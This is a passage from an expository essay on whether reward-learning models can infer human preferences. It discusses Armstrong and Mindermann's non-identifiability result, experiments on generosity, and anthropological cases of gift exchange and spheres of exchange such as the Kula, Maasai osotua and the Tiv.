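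The students gave more when giving was cheaper. With 75 tokens, they passed on an average of 22.7 when a token was worth twice as much to the partner as to the giver, and 15.5 when it was worth half as much. Only 18 of the 176 students violated any of the consistency axioms, and a minute change in the choices would have removed the violation for 14 of them. By a conventional measure of severity, only three students, or 1.7%, had serious violations.

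A test that almost everyone passes may be easy, so Andreoni and Miller also simulated people who choose at random. Of these simulated people, 78% violated the axioms on eight problems and 95% did on eleven. They then simulated students by drawing each choice at random from those that real students had made on the same problem. Of these simulated students, 76% violated the axioms on eight problems and 86% did on eleven. So the real students' consistency did not come from an easy set of problems, or from everyone making similar choices.

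The students were consistent in different ways. Forty kept everything, 25 always equalized the two payoffs, and 11 gave each token to whoever would get more from it. These three rules correspond to simple utility functions and exactly describe the choices of 43% of the students. Andreoni and Miller sorted the rest by which rule they came closest to. In an extra task, where the split of tokens was fixed and students chose only how much each token was worth, 8 of 34 were spiteful and cut both people's earnings, mostly when the partner stood to get more. The choices of four of these eight still fitted a utility function of a standard shape, if the function allowed for disliking the other person's gain.

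This is strong evidence that generosity does not refute utility maximization. It is weaker evidence about gifts between relatives, because the experiment was market-like in nearly every respect. Each student saw a stated price of giving, dealt with a stranger and owed nothing afterwards. Even ordinary purchases can be inconsistent. Andreoni and Miller cite an experiment with eight goods, ranging from Coca-Cola to video games, in which 95% of participants violated GARP, although that test used more goods than theirs and did not grade violations by severity.

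Andreoni and Miller also tested their estimated utility functions against other people's experiments. For a cooperation game in which players had cooperated 20% of the time, the functions implied a rate between 6% and 22%, which is correct but not very precise. When giving a dollar cost a dollar, their students gave away 23%, almost exactly the share given in an earlier study. But Andreoni and Miller left out of this comparison two prominent studies in which giving averaged 9% and 15%, because a stricter anonymity procedure had apparently changed the situation. A utility function defined only over the two people's payoffs cannot predict that drop.

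### Rewards that only restate behaviour

A reward learner can produce an empty explanation automatically if it may assign a separate utility to each option in each situation. It can set U(c) = ln P(c), and the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 then returns exactly the observed frequencies. For the commuter who takes the ferry on 73% of mornings, the utilities are ln 0.73 ≈ −0.31 for the ferry and ln 0.27 ≈ −1.31 for the bus. These utilities fit perfectly, but they only restate the record and give no information about what the commuter would do if the city opened a tram line. The Boltzmann rule restricts behaviour only when the same utilities have to account for choices in several situations.

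The problem gets worse if the learner must also infer how well people pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into a policy π. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. A learner that observes the policy has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

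Many pairs qualify. Take a fisher who gives part of every catch to a cousin. The ordinary explanation is that the fisher cares about the cousin and acts sensibly on that, but all of these fit equally well:

| Planner | Reward function | The fisher, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and follows a routine |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π prescribes, 0 for any other | Wants to do exactly what π prescribes |
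| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π prescribes, 0 for any other | Hates each of these actions and always does the worst thing |
| The ordinary planner with its aim reversed | The ordinary reward function with its sign reversed | Wants to harm the cousin and fails every time |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Watching the fisher for longer does not help, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows the policy perfectly. A robot that acts on the wrong pair can do great harm, because whatever it does, some reward function compatible with everything it has seen makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

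When many theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, so no program for a pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. A program for a degenerate pair is close to that minimum because it needs only the policy and a few extra lines. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function adds almost no length, so a preference for simplicity cannot separate a reward function from its opposite.

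They also argue that the ordinary explanation is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record where people go wrong and by how much. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to treat this effect as a bias and give its size. The first two degenerate pairs in the table contain no biases, since under them everything the person does is optimal.

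### Replies to Armstrong and Mindermann

One referee for NeurIPS 2018, a machine-learning conference, wrote that the paper's proof about arbitrary planners added little to a 2017 result. The same referee complained that the paper put no limit on the "few extra lines", and if many are allowed, an enormous number of pairs count as simple. This referee still expected the main claim to hold and raised the paper's score after the authors responded. Another referee pointed out that existing methods perform well enough in practice even though they cannot guarantee recovery of the true reward.

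The claim that the ordinary explanation is longer is the weakest step, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They give good reasons to think that an ordinary explanation in terms of wants and biases is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If wants and biases produce that behaviour, the shortest program for it may have to represent them, and the ordinary explanation might then be as short as any other. This objection doesn't affect the argument about reversed signs.

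*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this problem to one in physics, where different theories can make identical predictions, and notes that data can never change the relative probability of two such theories. This doesn't undermine physics for someone who only wants predictions, because both theories give the same ones. But a robot that is supposed to help the fisher has to act on the reward function, and a function and its opposite call for opposite actions.

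Most other replies accept the result and add assumptions. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that anyone who knows both the planner and the policy can deduce the reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to learn the planner by starting from one that makes only random errors and adjusting it to fit someone whose errors are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early version as a promising first attempt.

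Biases can even help a learner that accounts for them. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates people who must go round a hole to reach a large reward, with a smaller one closer by. A rational person always makes the detour, so the route does not show whether the smaller reward is worth anything. A short-sighted person stops for the smaller reward whenever it is worth something, which reveals that it is. But a learner that assumed this person was rational would infer that the smaller reward was worth more than the large one.

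Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions a learner needs "normative" because they determine what counts as a mistake. People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong described a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an article that is "obviously" not clickbait. The programmer treats this as a bug, but fixing it puts the programmer's own values into the filter. Armstrong said this works because people's values tend to be very similar.

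That is less reassuring when the learner and the people it observes come from different societies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. An American developer might see the fisher's gifts as a failure to save, while the fisher's neighbours might think it a mistake to sell the whole catch. Even the first pair in the table, the person who follows a routine whatever the reward, is not always absurd, since it fairly describes how a cultivator in Gonda paid the barber's customary share.

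### Three tests of failure

Plattner's review describes a model that fitted the data well but misrepresented how the choices were made. The anthropologist Hugh Gladwin programmed artificial house buyers never to exceed a price limit, however attractive the house. He then analysed their purchases with a model in which buyers accept a higher price for a better location or appearance. The model fitted, and an analyst who had not written the program would have accepted it. Gladwin pointed out that such an error may stay hidden until the situation changes. If a beautiful house came up just above a buyer's limit, the model might predict a sale that could never happen.

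Three separate tests are therefore needed to judge a utility-maximizing model of people:

- **Representation:** Does any utility function fit the behaviour, given a description of the options fixed in advance? A cycle that persists over many choices is a failure.
- **Identification:** Could unlimited data of the kind available single out the right reward function, apart from harmless differences such as its scale? The fisher's four alternative explanations show how this can fail even when the fit is perfect.
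- **Prediction:** Does the recovered function forecast behaviour correctly in a new setting, for example with different prices, partners or customs? Gladwin's model is at risk of failing here.

The emptiness objection applies directly to representation. If researchers can redescribe the options after seeing the choices, they can represent any behaviour as utility maximization, so doing so shows nothing. The same freedom makes identification harder, because each added detail lets more reward functions fit. The objection doesn't apply to prediction as long as the learner commits to a reward function, and to a way of applying it, before the new choices are made. If Gonda abolished the barber's share and the payments stopped, an analyst could still write down a new utility function in which the cultivators' tastes changed that day, but a learner that had predicted further payments would have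 been wrong.

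## What would a reward learner infer from gift exchange?

Substantivists expected the theory of choice to fail most clearly where people give things away instead of selling them. Anthropologists have described several gift systems in enough detail to work out what a reward learner would infer from them, and food-sharing researchers have measured who gives how much to whom.

### The Kula ring

The Kula is an exchange of shell ornaments around a ring of islands off eastern New Guinea, including the Trobriands. In *Kula; the Circulating Exchange of Valuables*, Malinowski (1920) described two kinds of ornament that travel around the ring in opposite directions, necklaces clockwise and armshells anticlockwise. People hardly ever wear them. A man who receives a fine piece gains renown by displaying it and telling how he got it, but he must pass it on within a year or two or his partners will think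 him stingy.

A man can exchange armshells and necklaces only with lifelong partners. In the village of Sinaketa, a young commoner has a few partners and an old chief has a couple of hundred. When an expedition arrives from the island of Dobu, a Sinaketa man gives his partner a pair of armshells as an opening gift. The next year he sails to Dobu, where the partner owes him a necklace of equal value. If the partner has none good enough, he gives a smaller necklace as a sign of good faith. The Sinaketa man must repay that with small armshells, and the original debt stays open until a final gift settles it. Nobody haggles, because the giver decides what counts as equal, and a disappointed partner can grumble but cannot force a better return. The islanders also practise ordinary barter, for which they have a separate word, to stock up on combs and baskets before a voyage.

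Suppose a reward learner records only what a Sinaketa man owns and what he hands over. He gives pigs and axe blades to a partner in the hope of getting a famous pair of armshells. The next year he gives the armshells to someone else and gets nothing in return that day. If the reward depends only on his possessions, he appears both to want the armshells and to want to get rid of them. The contradiction disappears once the state includes who the partner is, what each man owes the other, and how long he has held the armshells. The state also has to include where the partner lives, because he may pass armshells only to the south and necklaces only to the north.

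The ban on haggling removes some of the evidence a learner would have in a market. A shopper who refuses a necklace at 30 coins and buys it at 20 reveals roughly what it is worth to them. A Kula partner takes what he is given, so his acceptance is not evidence that he is satisfied.

Hann and James note in *Argonauts Revisited* that the French sociologist Marcel Mauss drew on Malinowski's material almost as soon as it appeared. Mauss argued that gifts look voluntary but rest on obligations to give, to accept, and to reciprocate. As with the barber's share in Gonda, a learner that treats such a gift as a free choice will mistake an obligation for a preference. The designer can correct this by including a penalty for refusal in the model, and the Boltzmann rule will then fit the behaviour.

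It is hard to decide where a model should represent the penalty for refusing an obligation. People may keep an obligation because they think it right, or because a refusal would start gossip and lose them a partner. Conscience belongs in the reward function, while gossip belongs in the part of the model that describes how the world changes after an action. Models based on either motive can fit behavior in a village equally well, but they make different predictions about someone who moves to a city where nobody gossips about them.

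### Need and debt among the Maasai

Maasai herders in Kenya and Tanzania call one kind of gift relationship *osotua*, which means "umbilical cord". In *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*, Cronk (2007) interviewed ten men about it, and they agreed on nearly everything. A partner may ask only when in real need, and only for as much as the need requires. The other partner gives if able. The gift creates no debt, and it is wrong even to speak of paying for it. Livestock may go mostly or entirely to one partner if that partner is the one in need. The relationship never lapses, however long the partners go without a gift, and their children inherit it.

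The Maasai also lend animals under different rules, called *esile*, or "debt", which require the borrower to return an animal at least as valuable. In *Cooperation in an Uncertain World*, Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues (2016) simulated pairs of herders under each set of rules. Each herder starts with 70 animals and needs at least 64 to support a household of about six. Under the osotua rules, a herder who falls below 64 asks for help, and the partner gives the amount requested if that leaves the partner with at least 64.

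A fixed reward function can reproduce this way of giving. For example, let the giver's utility be

U = own herd − 10 × (own shortfall below 64) − 2 × (partner's shortfall below 64)

A giver with 90 animals whose partner has 58 will give six. Each of the six lowers the giver's utility by 1 for the lost animal and raises it by 2 by reducing the partner's shortfall, while a seventh would lower it by 1 and add nothing. A giver with only 66 will give two, because a third would lower the giver's utility by 11 and raise it by 2. The weights 10 and 2 are arbitrary, and many others would produce the same gifts.

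Past gifts do not appear in the formula, so in this respect osotua is easier for a reward learner to model than an ordinary loan, even though it looks very unlike a market. Aktipis and colleagues point out that simulated herders who keep accounts have to remember past transfers, whereas those who give according to need have to know only the size of their own herd and whether they can spare what a partner asks for.

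The formula does worse at predicting requests. It includes no penalty for asking, so it predicts that a herder with 90 animals would keep asking a partner with 200 for more. Real herders show restraint, and the benefit to the herds does not obviously explain it. *In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need* reports simulations in which refusing to help always did long-term harm, but greedy requests did little or none. Yet Tanzanian Maasai generally kept to the rules when the researchers asked them about hypothetical cases. A modeller would have to add a separate penalty for asking without need.

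The learner also needs data from bad years. In good years nobody asks for help and nobody gives it, so the records fit any weight on the partner's shortfall, including zero. A learner that inferred a weight of zero would predict that nobody will help in a drought.

### Adding partners and history

In *Stone Age Economics* (1972), the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins proposed that the form of an exchange depends on social distance. Close kin practise generalized reciprocity, helping one another without keeping track of returns. People who are less close practise balanced reciprocity, in which the recipient returns something of about equal value within a limited time. With strangers, people are more likely to practise negative reciprocity, which means trying to get something for nothing, whether by hard bargaining or theft.

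The scheme is a useful first guess about which features a learner needs, but social distance alone is not enough. Aktipis and colleagues find that balanced reciprocity describes Maasai debts fairly well. Osotua fits the scheme less well because, like generalized reciprocity, it ignores returns, but it binds particular individuals instead of a whole household or band. In an experiment with Kenyan Maasai, Archambault, Kalenscher and de Laat (*Generosity and livelihoods*, 2020) found that sharing depended on the kind of good as well as on social distance.

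An invented example shows how much the features matter. A fisher comes home with a catch, and someone asks for part of it. The fisher agrees to 95% of requests from kin, 80% from neighbours who gave last time, 30% from neighbours who did not, and 5% from strangers. All four kinds of request are equally common.

| Who asks | Actual rate | Prediction without partner or history | Prediction with partner only | Log-odds with both |
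|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin | 95% | 52.5% | 95% | 2.9 |
| Neighbour who gave last time | 80% | 52.5% | 55% | 1.4 |
| Neighbour who did not | 30% | 52.5% | 55% | −0.8 |
| Stranger | 5% | 52.5% | 5% | −2.9 |

A learner that ignores both partner and history can do no better than predict the average, 52.5%, every time. The log-odds of that figure are 0.1, so with β at 1 the fisher looks almost indifferent between giving and keeping to the learner, despite being far from indifferent in any of the four cases. The average also depends on who asks. If the fisher moves to a port where nine requests in ten come from strangers and the rest from kin, the true rate falls to 14%, but the learner still predicts 52.5%.

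Including the partner in the model corrects the predictions for kin and strangers but leaves the prediction for neighbours at 55%, which is wrong for both kinds of neighbour. Adding what happened last time corrects the predictions for neighbours too, and gives the log-odds in the last column.

So far, however, the learner has only restated the behaviour, using four numbers to describe four rates. Its model becomes testable once it assumes some structure. Suppose the learner infers from the fisher's refusals that the log-odds of giving fall by 1 when kin ask for a whole basket instead of a few fish, and it assumes the same drop for everyone else. It then predicts that the fisher will give a basket to kin 87% of the time, to the neighbour who gave last time 60%, to the one who did not 14%, and to a stranger 2%. If the fisher gives the reciprocating neighbour a basket just as readily as a few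 fish, the model is wrong.

### What past gifts do to the state

Under the Markov condition, the next state and the reward in a Markov decision process depend only on the present state and action. The model can therefore take account of whether the neighbour gave last time, as with a promise, only if the designer records it in the state, for example as an entry that reads "gave last time" or "did not".

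One such entry is easy to add, but a village needs many. For a household with 35 neighbours, there are 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, combinations of neighbours who did and did not give last time. Designers usually avoid this by assuming that dealings with one neighbour don't affect dealings with another, so each decision needs only one entry. That assumption may be reasonable for gifts of a few fish, but it fails in the Kula, where several partners compete for the same famous armshells and a gift to one disappoints the others.

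Islanders and herders also have to keep track of all this, and they do it partly through names. Kula traders have different words for an opening gift, an interim gift and the gift that closes the exchange, so anyone who hears the word knows what remains due. Aktipis and colleagues report that a Maasai creditor who forgives an unpaid debt may then call the debtor *Pasile*, "one whose debt I have forgiven", which is both a mild public reproach and a credit record. The word osotua can stand for a long history. One man Cronk interviewed traced his family's bond with another family to an act of vengeance some decades earlier, when a host poisoned two visitors after learning that they had killed his osotua partner.

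A designer who knows these terms can replace decades of records with a single entry. Otherwise, the designer has to guess which features matter, and a plausible guess can be badly wrong. For example, if the designer uses the fisher's feature, "gave last time", for osotua, a partner who has received cattle for ten years and returned none will look like someone to refuse, even though the rules of osotua require the giver to help again.

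### Insurance, delayed trade or prestige?

On formalist readings, a gift could be insurance against a bad season, delayed trade, or a way to gain prestige. Each reading predicts a different pattern of giving. If gifts are insurance, they should go to whoever has just had bad luck. If they are delayed trade, people should give most to those who give to them, and the amounts given and received should roughly balance. If they are a way to gain prestige, people should prefer to give where others will notice.

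The best evidence for delayed trade comes from a village of about 36 households on the coast of Mindanao in the Philippines, most of them Sama, a people who traditionally lived on boats. *Inter-household transfers of material goods among Sama "sea nomads" of the Philippines* (Phelps, Pitogo and colleagues, 2023) uses 493 reports, collected over three and a half years, of what a household had produced, given and received in the previous 24 hours. The study excluded sales and formal loans, yet what households received from one another was worth nearly as much as what they earned.

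On an average day, a household received about 11 US cents' worth of goods from any one other household. It received about 9 cents more for each standard deviation in what it gave that household over the whole study, and 7.5 cents more for each standard deviation in what it gave that day. The corresponding figures were 6 cents for kinship and less than 2 cents for the income gap, although the gap mattered more between relatives. Kinship and need therefore don't fully explain the link between giving and receiving.

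Studies of foragers find similar patterns. *Reciprocal altruism rather than kin selection* (2008) reports that Ache households in Paraguay favoured relatives who had given them more in the past over relatives who would have benefited more. *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children* (Crittenden and Zes, 2015) found that most pairs of children who shared food did so in both directions, whether or not they were related. *The Relative Importance of "Cooperative Context" and Kinship in Structuring Cooperative Behavior* cites a substantial but partial return among the Hiwi of South America: for every kilogram of meat and other food that a family gave another, it later received 0.69 kg of meat and 0.08 kg of other food.

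Such correlations do not prove that people give in order to receive. Gurven (2006), in *Evolution of contingent cooperation*, warns that neighbours and close relatives may give to each other because they are neighbours and relatives, which would look like reciprocity even if nobody kept track of what they were owed. Phelps and colleagues controlled for kinship and the distance between houses, but not for friendship, which could produce the same pattern. Their long-run measure of giving also covers the whole study, including days after the transfer it is supposed to explain. If osotua partners behave as they told Cronk they do, livestock can go one way indefinitely, which directly contradicts the delayed-trade reading.

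The Philippine records also contain some evidence of insurance. A household received about 44 cents less on a day when its income was one standard deviation higher, but about 27 cents more if its fishing income over the previous six months was one standard deviation higher. Help therefore went to households having a bad day, but not especially to poor households. One would expect this if fairly successful households insured one another and kept up the arrangement by returning gifts. Insurance and delayed trade would then describe the same practice, and a correlation between giving and receiving could not distinguish them.

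Simulations show that osotua would also work as insurance. In Aktipis and colleagues' model, pairs of herders who gave according to need kept their herds alive longer than pairs who kept accounts, provided they agreed to at least 80% of the requests they were able to meet. Wealth was also more equal. *Need-Based Transfers Enhance Resilience to Shocks* (Campennì, Cronk and Aktipis, 2021) extended the model to networks of 30 to 100 households and found that need-based giving did better when disasters struck households at different times. Maasai often look for partners in other ecological zones, where the risks are different. But when drought and disease struck everyone at once in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, social relations broke down and sections of the Maasai fought one another.

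But as with Turu customs, a rule can protect herds even if herders follow it for another reason. One herder may give out of respect for an inherited bond and another to hedge against drought, yet both may hand over the same animals for years.

Evidence on prestige is mixed. Renown is one of the rewards of the Kula, but a generous trader also attracts more valuables than a stingy one, so prestige and profit are hard to separate as motives. In *Natural Cooperators*, Jaeggi and Gurven describe interviews in which Ache and Hadza men chose between two imaginary foraging groups. One had better hunters and few unmarried women, which would help a man feed his family. The other had poor hunters and many unmarried women, which would give him a chance to show off. Most men chose the group with better hunters. Among the Ache, only unmarried men and older men without dependent children chose the other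 group. These answers are evidence against showing off to women as the main reason for hunting, but the choices were hypothetical, and the interviews did not test whether men share meat to impress allies or rivals.

Some sharing does not fit any of the three formalist readings well, because the giver is responding to pressure. Dolan (2026), in *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*, describes a game in which Hadza adults could either give food or take it from others. Shares usually became equal only when people took from those who had more. A learner that recorded only the final division, or that treated every transfer as the owner's choice, would infer that the owners prefer equal shares.

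A reward learner trained on villagers' descriptions of gift exchange would learn something different from one trained on their transfers. When Phelps and colleagues interviewed 36 villagers, 79% said that lower-income households receive more. Asked to describe the biggest recipients, 15 mentioned low income and only three mentioned sharing a lot with others, although in the records, giving predicted receiving better than income did. The researchers suggest that villagers may not count a household as a recipient if it also gives a lot away.

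None of these motives predicts individual gifts well. In the Philippine village, the model that included reciprocity, kinship, distance, age and income explained about 12% of the variation in what one household received from another on a given day, and about 38% in the averages over the whole study. Averages are easier to predict because a single day depends on who had a good catch and who was at home. A robot deciding whether to hand over today's fish would need the daily prediction.

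The mixture of motives also varies between societies. In an experiment with the Agta, foragers who also live in the Philippines, Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2018) found that need predicted transfers better than cooperative people's tendency to group together did (*A friend in need is a friend indeed*). *Quantifying the relationship between food sharing practices and socio-ecological variables* compared 22 small-scale societies in the Americas and Siberia and found that ecology, geography and economy alone could not explain the differences in their sharing practices. A designer therefore cannot infer the right reward function from a village's climate and livelihood alone.

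Which explanation of the gifts is right matters most when circumstances change. Suppose a government offered the Philippine villagers cheap insurance against bad catches. If they share mainly to insure one another, gifts should fall. If they share to gain a good name, gifts should continue as long as neighbours notice them. If they share because others press them to, gifts should continue as long as people keep asking.

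## Can one scale of value represent goods that people refuse to trade?

A designer can add partners, debts and past gifts to the model's state and still give every outcome a single number. Those numbers imply exchange rates. If a cow is worth 12 and a basket of yams 0.1, an owner who cares only about cows and yams should trade the cow for more than 120 baskets. Yet people in every society seem to refuse some exchanges whatever they are offered. Anthropologists most often cite the example of the Tiv, who farm in eastern Nigeria.

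### The Tiv spheres of exchange

In *The Impact of Money on an African Subsistence Economy*, which builds on a 1955 article, Bohannan (1959) argued that the Tiv economy had three separate spheres of exchange before colonial money arrived. Röschenthaler's history of the idea, *Tauschsphären* (2010), lists what belonged to each.

| Sphere | Contents | How people exchanged them |
|---|---|---|
| Subsistence | Yams, vegetables, chickens, goats, hoes, pots | Sellers, mostly women, haggled at markets |
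| Prestige | Cattle, horses, slaves, white cloth, brass rods, medicines, ritual offices | Older men acquired most of them, largely through long-distance trade |
| Rights in people | Rights in women and their children | Heads of families married their daughters into one another's groups |

Exchange within a sphere was morally neutral. Moving wealth between spheres, which Bohannan called conversion, was rarer and affected a person's standing. A man who turned food into brass rods, or rods into a marriage, won admiration. The reverse was disgraceful, and people did it only in emergencies. A cattle owner who ran short of food would ask relatives for help before selling a cow. The place of sale also mattered. Igbo traders once brought two horses to a marketplace, and the offer seemed so odd that nobody bought them.

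The Tiv ranked their spheres of exchange, so they could compare goods from different spheres at least roughly. According to Bohannan, though, they had no accepted rate for trading goods in one sphere for goods in another.

Part of the barrier was practical. The anthropologist Keith Hart, in a critique in Savage Minds' *Anthro Classics Online* (2010), points out that food is bulky, cheap and quick to rot, and asks how many peas it would take to buy a slave. Bohannan thought that the rods were indivisible and therefore too valuable for everyday purchases, but Latham's *Currency, Credit and Capitalism on the Cross River in the pre-colonial era* (1970) reports that people elsewhere in the region divided rods into wires and bought ordinary goods with them. A learner that never saw a Tiv elder spend a rod on peas might infer a deep reluctance to do so, even if the only obstacle was that the elder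 couldn't get change.

### How closed were the spheres?

Fredrik Barth's 1967 essay "Economic Spheres in Darfur" describes a similar barrier among the Fur of western Sudan. They sold many crops for cash but exchanged labour separately. A farmer who needed help brewed millet beer and invited the neighbours to a work party. A merchant from outside bought millet where it was cheap, turned it into beer, used the beer to attract workers to a plot of tomatoes, and sold the tomatoes for many times what the millet had cost.

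The merchant behaved as a formalist would expect, and his profit shows that goods could cross the barrier. His workers' behaviour is harder to interpret. A learner that puts beer, labour and cash on one scale would infer from the work party that the workers would accept a very low wage. But a work party also offers company and a chance to meet obligations to neighbours, so their willingness to come for beer is weak evidence about whether they would come for the price of the beer in coins.

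Later writers found that the Tiv, too, sometimes exchanged goods across spheres. A Tiv blacksmith named Sai once made a spear for the non-Tiv ruler of Takum and received a slave in return. According to Röschenthaler, some formalists, including Schneider, denied that spheres existed. Others thought the spheres were so permeable that the goods must have been commensurable, and regarded upward conversion as ordinary profit-seeking.

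Jane Guyer, an anthropologist who studied money in West Africa, argued in 2004 that Tiv trade makes more sense when viewed regionally. Someone saving rods for a marriage outside the group had good reason not to spend them on local food. Refusing to sell a rod for yams would then reflect what else the rod could buy, which is how economists explain most refusals to sell.

Other anthropologists explain the barriers by who gained from them. Röschenthaler describes the neo-Marxist view that older men controlled marriage to keep younger men dependent on them. Mary Douglas and Baron Isherwood found something similar among the Lele of central Africa, whose elders accepted only goods, not money, as marriage payments. Young men could earn wages and the elders could not, so the elders would have lost control over who married if they had accepted cash. Yet the same elders gave a discount to debtors who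 repaid them in goods instead of cash, so they had a rate of exchange between the two even though they refused cash for a marriage.

Bohannan feared that colonial money would dissolve the Tiv spheres of exchange, because anyone could now sell food, save the proceeds and pay for a marriage without the elders' help. But Tiv land was still not for sale in the 1950s, despite growing scarcity. Guyer warned against assuming that money makes all goods equivalent. *Cattle, Currencies, and the Politics of Commensuration on a Colonial Frontier* reports her finding that West Africans often used money to exchange things they did not regard as equivalent. This fits a utility model, in which two people trade because each prefers what the other has.

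### Taboo trade-offs

Refusing to compare two things is different from refusing to exchange them. Hart remarks that British people would think it crazy to ask how many toilet rolls a BMW is worth, although both have a price in pounds. Some comparisons are also offensive. *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) defines its title term as any explicit comparison or transaction that violates people's deep convictions about a relationship and its values. Putting a price on a friendship, for instance, suggests that one is not really a friend. Fiske and Tetlock call two values constitutively incommensurable when people believe that weighing one against the other undermines it. This differs from the difficulty of comparing unfamiliar things, which practice can reduce.

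Fiske and Tetlock describe four basic kinds of relationship, each of which allows a different amount of arithmetic. In communal sharing, as in a close family, people either belong or do not, and nobody keeps accounts. In authority relationships, people are ranked, but the distances between ranks have no meaning. Balanced exchange lets people add and subtract favours. Only market pricing makes ratios, and therefore prices, meaningful. Fiske and Tetlock imagine someone who asks to join a car pool of four people but wants to drive only every eighth day, instead of every fifth, because her Mercedes is more comfortable. The others could work out what a comfortable ride is worth, since they did something similar when they chose their own cars. But they would probably resent the proposal, because people in a car pool expect to take equal turns, regardless of what each ride is worth.

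If people refuse to trade some goods, a learner can't expect to find an exchange rate between every pair of goods. The Boltzmann rule depends on the size of the differences between utilities, which a ranking alone doesn't provide. The learner also can't tell which trades are taboo by examining the goods. In nineteenth-century West Africa, people thought it respectable to discuss how many brass rods to give for a slave or a wife. In many rural areas there, people still find it ridiculous to ask how many francs someone would take for a millet field.

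Fiske and Tetlock present much of this as hypotheses, supported by examples and some pilot data. The evidence that taboo trade-offs provoke strong reactions is firmer. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues cite experiments from 2000 in which Tetlock and others presented people with proposals to trade sacred values for money. The participants responded with moral outrage and tried to cleanse themselves morally.

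People may make a comparison in practice even if it outrages them. Fiske and Tetlock acknowledge that everyone constantly divides time between relationships. They describe a lawyer who is about to leave for an anniversary dinner when a senior partner asks him to stay and help until past midnight. The lawyer would be insulted if asked to price an evening with his wife, but an observer could estimate a price from a year of such choices. A learner that watches behaviour might therefore infer an exchange rate that the person would refuse to state and would be ashamed to see written down.

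### Four explanations of a refusal

An invented example shows what a reward learner makes of a refusal. A cattle owner receives offers of food for a cow. The learner has worked out from the owner's other choices that food is worth 0.1 utils a unit, a util being one unit on the utility scale, and it sets β at 1. The owner turns down offers of up to 100 units, and the learner's fit gives the cow a value of 12 utils. For an offer of n units, the predicted chance of a refusal is

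P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(12 − 0.1n)))

| Offer of food | Utility gap in favour of keeping the cow | Predicted chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 7 | 99.9% |
| 100 units | 2 | 88% |
| 120 units | 0 | 50% |
| 200 units | −8 | 0.03% |

The learner predicts with near certainty that the owner will sell for 200 units, although its data include no sales. If the owner refused every offer, a value of 50 would make those refusals even more likely than a value of 12 does, and so would any higher value. The procedure stopped at 12 because it penalizes extreme scores, as many do to keep estimates stable. With a value of 50, the owner would also refuse 200 units and would start to sell at around 500. The model can represent the refusals, but the data cannot identify the owner's price, so the forecast for 200 units depends on how strongly the procedure penalizes extreme scores.

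There may also be no price to find. At least four explanations fit the same refusals.

| Why the owner refuses | Offer of 200 units | Further evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The price is very high | Sells if the price is below 200 | Some larger offer succeeds |
| Cattle come before food in a lexicographic ordering | Refuses | No amount of food succeeds, and the owner would give up any amount of food for another cow |
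| The owner's preferences are incomplete, with no ranking between the cow and the food | The preferences do not settle it | Slightly improving either side does not settle it either |
| A rule removes the option | Refuses | The amount makes no difference, but lifting the rule does |

A lexicographic ordering ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. An owner who ranks cattle before food considers food only when the options include equally many cattle.

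Incomplete preferences are easy to confuse with indifference. An owner who is indifferent between keeping a cow and selling it for 120 units of food would prefer to sell it for 130, and the Boltzmann rule would raise the chance of a sale from 50% to 73%. An owner who cannot rank the cow and the food might refuse both offers, and might also refuse to trade 130 units of food for a cow if they started with the food. Neither refusal proves that the person can't rank the two, because people who dislike losses tend to keep whatever they already have.

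An owner who follows a rule against selling a cow may never have considered selling it. Iliev and colleagues cite Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca's definition of protected values as values that resist trade-offs, especially with money. Baron and Spranca suggest that these values come from rules about what one may do. A refusal that follows from such a rule gives no information about what the cow is worth to the owner. A learner that infers the cow's worth from the refusal wrongly treats selling as one of the options the owner was choosing among, the same mistake it made with the shopper who never saw the cheaper peanuts.

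The Tiv evidence rules out the explanation that people ranked cattle strictly above other goods. People with that ranking would starve rather than sell their cattle, but Tiv owners sold cattle when they were desperate. Incomplete preferences also fit the evidence poorly, since people admired upward conversions and despised downward ones. They may still have been unable to rank particular bundles, such as one cow and a very large store of yams.

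Two explanations remain. Owners may require a large amount of food in exchange, and less when the household is hungry, or they may follow a rule against the trade that allows exceptions in emergencies. To decide between these, an observer would have to see someone offer a well-fed owner an enormous amount of food. Such offers must have been rare, because food was so hard to store and carry. Disgrace also fits both explanations, because a designer can treat it as a loss that raises the amount of food owners require or as the penalty that enforces the rule.

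### When no utility function exists

In theory, a person with lexicographic preferences can rank every pair of options consistently and still have no utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* credits the proof to the economist Gérard Debreu. His result applies when both goods can vary continuously, as when a person chooses between combinations of silver dust and flour and always puts silver first.

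1. Assume that a utility function U exists. For any weight of silver x, having x with a kilo of flour is better than having x with none, so U(x, 1) is greater than U(x, 0). There is a gap between these two numbers.
2. A larger weight of silver, y, is better whatever happens to the flour, so U(y, 0) is greater than U(x, 1). The gap for y therefore lies entirely above the gap for x, and no two gaps overlap.
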